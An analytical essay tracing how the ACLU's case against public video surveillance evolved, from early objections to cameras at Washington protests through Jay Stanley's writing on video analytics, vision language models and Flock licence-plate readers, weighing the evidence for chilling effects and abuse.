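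The ACLU's main source for its claim that cameras have a chilling effect was an opinion column by Jacob Sullum, who wrote that being watched by armed government agents "tends to put a damper on things". He predicted that people would learn to avoid reading alarming titles in public and to dress so they wouldn't look like criminals. The ACLU also cited the British finding that camera operators watched people who seemed "out of time and place", but this doesn't show that anyone dressed or behaved differently as a result.

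Others at the ACLU offered little more evidence. Block told the council that the mere presence of a camera "induces social conformity", and cited a magazine article by Jeffrey Rosen. Barnes acknowledged in an interview with the magazine In These Times that nobody knew how many people would stay away from protests for fear of surveillance.

Norris had not studied whether people conform because they expect someone to be watching, but he thought the effect would be much weaker in public places, where many people don't notice the cameras or have been drinking. He did find that operators paid special attention to anyone who seemed to be hiding from them, for instance by adjusting a baseball cap, so people who tried to protect their privacy could be watched more closely.

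This argument is also in some tension with the ACLU's claim that cameras don't deter crime, because it's unclear why a camera would deter a demonstrator but not a thief. One possible answer is that people respond to cameras when they plan ahead and have something to lose. The later research on crime is consistent with this, since cameras reduced property crime but had no significant effect on violence, which is often impulsive. People usually plan to attend a protest, and some have jobs or immigration cases to worry about. But this is an inference from the behaviour of criminals, and it doesn't replace evidence about demonstrators.

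Demonstrators in Washington had reason to think the police were watching them. EPIC obtained city records describing several occasions between 2000 and 2002 when police used video surveillance on political demonstrations. According to In These Times, the police first tested their new cameras on anti-globalisation marches in April 2000. They used them again at protests against the World Bank and International Monetary Fund in September 2002, and at an anti-abortion protest and two large anti-war protests early in 2003. The police said they generally watched these events without recording them.

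Block told the council that the police had put up the cameras "to track domestic protesters" and thought of terrorism only later. The dates support that order of events, and the department says it first used CCTV to manage major events, but neither establishes that it meant to track individuals. However, a council committee reported in 2004 that the department had sent undercover officers into political groups without evidence of crime, and had apparently arrested demonstrators pre-emptively. Those findings did not concern the cameras, but they made it reasonable for protesters to distrust the people operating them.

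In 2020, police in Portland, Oregon, streamed protests live on Twitter and zoomed in on individual faces. The Columbia Law Review article *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance* describes this case and argues that identifying peaceful protesters in this way exposes them to retaliation by employers and violence by extremists.

Stanley (2012) argued in an October blog post, *Does Surveillance Affect Us Even When We Can't Confirm We're Being Watched?*, that not knowing whether we are being watched does as much harm as being watched. He drew on a legal brief that quoted Kati Marton's memoir of 1950s Budapest. Her parents, both journalists, suspected that the government was spying on them but couldn't be sure. Her father drove evasively in case someone was following him, her mother tore the telephone from the wall, and many Hungarians avoided the family.

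These stories show how strongly people can react to surveillance they can't confirm. But the Martons lived under a dictatorship that used informers and punished dissent, and Stanley wrote that the United States was "no East Germany". He was also writing about eavesdropping, in support of an ACLU lawsuit over government wiretaps. The brief's more systematic evidence linked perceived surveillance to low morale among workers in New Jersey, and a perceived lack of privacy to stress in New Zealand cities. Neither study, as he described it, tested whether street cameras change what people do.

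In *Big brother*, Seymour and colleagues (2024) filmed 24 people with several CCTV cameras while testing how quickly they could detect a face hidden from awareness by flashing patterns. They detected it faster than 30 people who were not under surveillance, although they reported feeling only mildly watched. This suggests that cameras can affect perception without people noticing, but the experiment did not test whether people would skip a meeting or leave a book at home because of cameras. The paper also cites a review of earlier research in which cameras reduced antisocial behaviour by 16 percent. That is evidence that cameras can change conduct, though most people would welcome this particular change.

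Festic, Buchi and colleagues studied lawful activity online rather than in public places. They randomly assigned 827 people to read accounts of data surveillance at up to 19 points over six weeks. The accounts made participants less comfortable about sharing opinions, looking for information and disclosing things about themselves. But people who saw more accounts overall were not reliably less comfortable than those who saw fewer, and people who feel uncomfortable may still speak.

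Penney's broader theory, in *Chilling Effects* (2025), is that surveillance makes people conform to what they think others expect as well as censor themselves. Sullum predicted something similar. But Penney's best-known evidence is about internet use after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in 2013. On protests, Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) noted that there was still little research on how surveillance technology affects activists.

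The number of protests is at least a rough check on whether cameras deter people from protesting. Police could watch far more cameras in 2025 than in 2002, yet the United States may have had more protests in 2025 than ever before. Aboulafia (2025) acknowledged this possible record in *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors*, while arguing that surveillance does discourage people. Both could be true, because a count of protests doesn't include the people who stayed home. But a record number of protests would be hard to reconcile with the idea that cameras have made Americans in general afraid to protest.

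## What did Stanley keep and change when computers began to watch the video?

In 2002 the ACLU mostly assumed that people would watch the screens. That was no longer a safe assumption by February 2011, when Chicago owned or could view an estimated 10,000 cameras. The ACLU's Illinois affiliate reported that software there could search for a particular face and follow a person or vehicle down the street, "jumping from one camera to the next".

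Video analytics is software that interprets what a camera sees. Stanley wrote about it in an August 2012 post, *Video Analytics* (2012). He set aside face recognition and licence plate readers and discussed programs that track people through an area, detect abandoned objects, or learn how people normally move through a place and flag anyone who moves differently. He wrote that the civil liberties problems were to a great extent "only an intensification of the issues raised by video surveillance itself", and he linked to the ACLU's early page on its four objections to cameras. This is the closest he came to calling the early work a foundation. His 2019 report doesn't cite the page, though it reuses much of its material.

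Stanley appears to have written the unsigned ACLU page, though somebody revised it after 2004 and he may not have written every sentence. In a January 2014 ACLU post, "Private Cameras Will Hurt Privacy", he linked to "The Four Problems With Public Video Surveillance", dated it February 2002, and said that "when I wrote that piece" most cameras were still private and unconnected. A copy of that piece on a discussion site matches the unsigned page. The date he gave also suggests that Steinhardt's December 2002 testimony borrowed from the page, not the other way round.

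### From useless cameras to tolerable ones

The early page used the 20-minute limit on human attention as evidence that cameras didn't work. In 2012 Stanley drew a different lesson from the same weakness, writing that cameras had spread with so little protest partly because "most cameras, most of the time, are not monitored". If software did the monitoring, people might start to object.

Stanley built his longest work on the subject, *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (2019), around that thought. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2019), in *Video Surveillance by Computer*, called the report "fantastic". It begins with the collapse in the cost of collecting video. An industry study had estimated that the United States had one camera for every 8.1 people in 2014, or about 40 million cameras.

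Watching the video still took a lot of human work. Few cameras have a live viewer, and nobody looks at most recordings because nothing happens in them. Stanley quotes the same government experts on the 20-minute limit as the early page did. The cameras also had many owners, so piecing together one person's movements was laborious. People's actions therefore remained "practically obscure" even when recorded. Stanley took the phrase from a 1989 Supreme Court decision about criminal records that were public but scattered among many offices.

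Software removes that cost. A minute of low-resolution video contains about half a billion pixels, far too many for a programmer to write rules about. Deep learning avoids the need for such rules by training a program on large numbers of labelled examples. Labelled video had been scarce, but in 2016 Google announced a collection of six million YouTube videos sorted into 4,800 categories. The makers of self-driving cars were also paying for research that camera companies could use, since a program that drives a car must identify much of what a street camera records.

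Once watching video takes as little effort as recording it, practical obscurity ends. Stanley compares the change to cooling water, which only gets colder between 40 and 35 degrees Fahrenheit but turns to ice between 35 and 30.

The two arguments from limited human attention are compatible, because a tired guard overlooks both the robber and the innocent shopper. But the later argument weakens the early case in two ways. If inattention protected people, the cameras of 2002 did less harm than the ACLU's language implied. And fatigue is no reason to expect little from software, which doesn't tire. Some of the computer scientists Stanley quotes had already used human inattention to argue for their own work, writing that automated systems "mitigate this problem".

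Stanley replies that people should worry about the software whether or not it works, because guards will harass the wrong people if it makes mistakes and everyone will be watched if it doesn't. This is a better answer than the ACLU had in 2003, when Hilden accused it of calling surveillance both useless and dangerous. But Stanley doesn't try to estimate how much crime good software might prevent. He mentions beneficial uses, such as systems that alert lifeguards to drowning swimmers, though he says his subject is the harmful ones.

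### Many owners or one control room

Between those two works, Stanley also narrowed his criticism. In the first of two posts from January 2014, he called the spread of private cameras "probably unstoppable". Americans have a constitutional right to film in public, and only 14 percent of respondents in a poll he cited wanted fewer cameras in crowded public places. He thought private cameras were less dangerous than a police network because each records only a fragment of a person's day, which is the idea of practical obscurity, though he didn't use the term.

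The next day, in an ACLU post on the "shrinking rationale" for government camera systems, he argued that private cameras could supply "99% of the security benefits" of surveillance cameras. After a crime, police could ask nearby owners for their recordings, as they had after the Boston Marathon bombing. He gave no source for the figure, which can't be a measurement. The early page had treated help to detectives after an attack as a minor benefit, but Stanley now counted it as nearly all that cameras had to offer.

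Stanley saw little value in live monitoring. Quoting Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, he argued that terrorist attacks are so rare and varied that any system able to detect one would overwhelm the police with false alarms. He had no objection to New Orleans's voluntary list of private cameras, but thought that letting police watch such cameras live would produce a "super-charged version" of a central network. Washington's police can now watch private cameras live if the owners agree. In *Body Cameras Should Not Be Live-Streamed* (2016), Stanley described the police control room in Fresno, California, with its roughly 200 cameras, as the kind of centre that "has always inspired our opposition".

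### Does it matter if only a computer is watching?

The case against video analytics depends on people minding when a computer analyzes footage of them. In *Computers vs. Humans*, Stanley (2012) rejected some commentators' view that people have no reason to mind, and he gave his reasons the next day in *Privacy, Computers, and Consequences (Computers vs. Humans Part 2)* (2012). One of those commentators, Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had defended a plan to screen airline passengers by arguing that a computer scan isn't surveillance, because the computer "has no idea what those zeros and ones represent".

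Stanley argued that people fear the consequences of being watched, and are just used to those consequences coming from other people. They talk freely in front of someone who doesn't speak their language, or to a stranger in a stuck lift, because nothing will come of it. They confide in doctors and priests, who must keep secrets. He thought a computer that can alert a guard or put a name on a watch list is more dangerous than any of these listeners, and that stupidity makes it worse. He compared a stupid computer with such powers to a thuggish informant who jumps to conclusions.

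Stanley and Mac Donald disagreed less than he suggested. She had added the condition that the computer did not flag the passenger for further investigation, so she also thought consequences mattered. They differed over people whom the computer scans and clears. Mac Donald thought nothing had happened to them. Stanley's answer, in effect, was that they couldn't know beforehand that it would clear them, and may have behaved more cautiously as a result. For a camera that scans everyone on a street, his argument is the stronger one, provided that people know about the scanning and that alarms have unpleasant consequences.

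His stronger claim, that people fear only the consequences of being watched, is harder to accept. The woman in Merseyside whom camera operators allegedly spied on at home had reason to complain even if none of them ever told anyone. In his 2019 report, Stanley lists voyeurism among the abuses, yet he also defines the fear of being watched as a fear of "bad consequences". He had noticed a similar difficulty in 2012: people feel embarrassed in front of strangers they will never meet again. He attributed this to a remote chance that the story might spread, which seems strained. In the experiment by Seymour and colleagues, people under CCTV detected faces faster, which also suggests that being watched affects people even when little is at stake.

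None of this weakens Stanley's warning about software, which requires only that consequences be enough to frighten people, even if other things frighten them too. But he argued from everyday examples and cited no research on how people behave in front of cameras that assess them. The 2019 report relies on the same reasoning and cites the second post for it.

### What carried over and what was new

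| | The ACLU's early case | *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* |
|---|---|---|
| Chilling effects | People hold back because an officer may be watching | People try to look normal to software that flags the unusual |
| Abuse | Blackmail, voyeurism and spying on activists | The same abuses, with software finding the material |
| Discrimination | Operators single out Black people | Software flags people who are unusual in a place, or their clothes |
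| Effectiveness | Cameras don't reduce crime, and watchers tire | Software doesn't tire, but many products are unproven |
| Rules | Legal limits on recording, storage and sharing, with penalties | Approval by legislators, narrow purposes and no mass flagging of suspects |

In 2019, Stanley again cites the Washington blackmailer, the British control rooms and the FBI's spying on activists. He points out that following Martin Luther King took a lot of labour, and that the FBI could have used cameras with analytics to monitor hundreds of lesser-known people as well.

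Stanley changes one example each time he uses it. In 2003 he and Steinhardt imagined police questioning a Black man because he had visited a white suburb. In the 2019 version, nobody had to be prejudiced. An anomaly detector trained on ordinary days in that suburb might sound an alarm simply because people who looked like him had rarely appeared in the footage. By 2025 Stanley was worrying that a user could just type a request for an alert if a Black man entered the neighbourhood.

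The early page had repeated Sullum's prediction about what people would read and wear in public, but didn't explain how a bored operator would notice a book. Stanley now had an explanation, because researchers were training software to read text in street scenes, and he thought it might also read the titles of books people carry. Clothes were easier for software to recognize. In October 2012 he had written about a start-up whose software could pick out a pair of Ray-Bans in a music video (Stanley (2012), in *Newest Video Analytics Technique "Product Recognition" Aims to Judge You*). In 2019 he invented a young man called Robert, whom a shopping mall's cameras flag as a risk because of his T-shirt and tattoo. Robert drops a receipt, guards accuse him of littering and ban him, and some of his friends begin to dress more conservatively. The story shows how conformity could spread, but it isn't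 evidence that it has.

Over-enforcement was not among the four early objections, though Stanley had written a post called "Extreme Traffic Enforcement" in 2012. Cities ignore most people who cross an empty street against the light at 3 a.m. because catching them would cost too much. Cheap automated monitoring would remove that restraint, and a city that wanted the money could fine everyone. This harm would come from software working as intended. Stanley cites Ferguson, Missouri, where police were already pursuing residents over minor infractions. He doesn't consider that automatic enforcement might also make it harder for officers to pick on people they dislike, which was a large part of the problem in the British control rooms.

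The other major addition concerns emotion detection. Companies were selling software that supposedly recognised anger, fear and four other basic emotions from the face. Five scientists who reviewed more than a thousand papers for the Association for Psychological Science found no support for the assumption that facial movements readily reveal how someone feels. Stanley concluded that mind-reading by camera "is never going to be possible". The review is good evidence against the products, but it doesn't show that the technology will never work, and Stanley had been too pessimistic about face recognition in 2007. His worry about bodily measurements doesn't depend on any theory of emotion. Researchers could already use ordinary video to measure the heart rate of someone who kept still for 20 seconds, and heart rate can reveal illness.

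Stanley based much of this on scores of research papers and on companies' advertising. He took their claims more or less at face value, though he warned that the field was full of hype, so his report is a better guide to what engineers were attempting in 2019 than to what cameras actually did. Some of the technology was already in use. New York's police could reportedly search recordings from 6,000 cameras for someone in a red baseball cap. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the local school district announced that it was installing software meant to detect "anomalous" activity.

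### The rules he proposed

Stanley's 2019 report is far more specific about remedies than the one Hilden criticised, with fifteen recommendations for government alone. Elected legislators would have to approve any system after public debate. They should not approve significant uses until the agency had published an assessment of the effects on civil rights and shown that the technology worked. The ACLU had once used effectiveness as an argument against cameras, and now Stanley wanted agencies to prove it before approval. The rules would also apply when an agency used a private company's system.

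The most important recommendation is a ban on using analytics for "general public suspicion generation" or for collecting identifiable data on a mass scale. A related rule would stop cameras from flagging people who could not reasonably know that they were breaking a clear rule, so a forbidden door with an alarm would need a sign. Together these would rule out most anomaly detection in public places but still allow an alarm at a nuclear power plant, which Stanley had accepted in 2012. Stanley now decided what to accept mainly by the software's purpose, whereas in 2002 the ACLU had decided largely by the cameras' location.

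The recommendations are weaker on enforcement than the early proposals. They call for "enforceable" policies, audits and a right to correct false data but, unlike Block's 2002 bill, include no penalties. They also don't cover when police may search stored video for a suspect, or whether they need a warrant. That is a serious gap, because police value the video most for solving crimes.

Stanley hoped the courts would help, and argued that mass measurement of heart rates or tracking across a whole city would violate the Fourth Amendment. He cited *Carpenter*, the phone location case, but didn't mention that the ruling did not call conventional security cameras into question. A Texas Law Review article, *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, makes the harder argument that analytics across a city's cameras amounts to a search because it differs from simply filming.

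Stanley wanted to hold private companies to the same standards and bar them from using analytics to collect customer data for marketing. He recognised that the right to film in public limits the restrictions legislators can impose, but thought legislators could stop large companies from deploying cameras with analytics on a mass scale.

### Large AI models and Flock

The programs Stanley described in 2019 could detect only what their makers had trained them to detect. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025), he explained that vision language models remove that limit by combining image recognition with the general knowledge of a chatbot. A model might find a zebra without having seen a picture of one, because it has learned from text that a zebra looks like a striped horse. A user can ask in ordinary English for an alert when children walk across the lawn,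 or when somebody behaves suspiciously.

The price of analysing video had also fallen. Stanley estimated that Google's Gemini could do it for about 10 cents an hour. A camera that runs all year records 8,760 hours, so analysing everything would cost $876, which many shops could afford. Analysing everything from the 28,000 cameras that Washington's police can watch would cost about $24.5 million a year, nearly twice what the mayor budgeted in 2024 for new cameras and plate readers. In early 2025, cost still provided some protection against continuous analysis of a whole city, though a police force could save a great deal by analysing only video with movement.

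The industry was enthusiastic about the new models, and the head of Ambient.ai, a security company, called them the most significant development in the history of video analytics. He said they solved "all the problems" that had kept the older technology from spreading. Testers at IPVM, a firm that analyses the surveillance industry, were less sure, finding some of one product's results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". Researchers whom Stanley quoted found that most models struggled to count or to judge the relative positions of objects, and sometimes invented things. Those findings describe models from early 2025 or before, and AI has improved quickly since. Stanley also worried that software would be just reliable enough for guards to stop checking it, and that concern is more durable.

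Later that year he turned to Flock, a company whose networked cameras read licence plates. In July 2025, according to the ACLU's *Free Future* blog, he reported that Flock was using AI to alert police to drivers whose movements it classed as "suspicious". This was close to the general flagging of suspicious behaviour that he had wanted to ban in 2019. In August he wrote in *Flock's Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance* (2025) that mass surveillance "always expands beyond the uses for which it is initially justified". Steinhardt had told Washington's council much the same in 2002. By September Stanley was writing about autonomous drone patrols.

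Police and other supporters say that control rooms combining cameras, plate readers and face recognition make it easier to solve crimes and find suspects, according to the NCJA, a criminal justice association, in its summary of Marshall Project reporting. By one count, at least 135 such centres were running in the United States. In the Washington Examiner's *The cameras on your corner are building a file on you*, a critic of plate readers accepted that they had helped police recover stolen cars, find missing people and identify suspects.

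But surveillance doesn't always expand. According to a 2026 column in the Jewish World Review, dozens of places have cancelled contracts with Flock since 2025, some because police had used the system for immigration enforcement and others because officers had abused it. The ACLU has published a model resolution for cities that want to cancel theirs.
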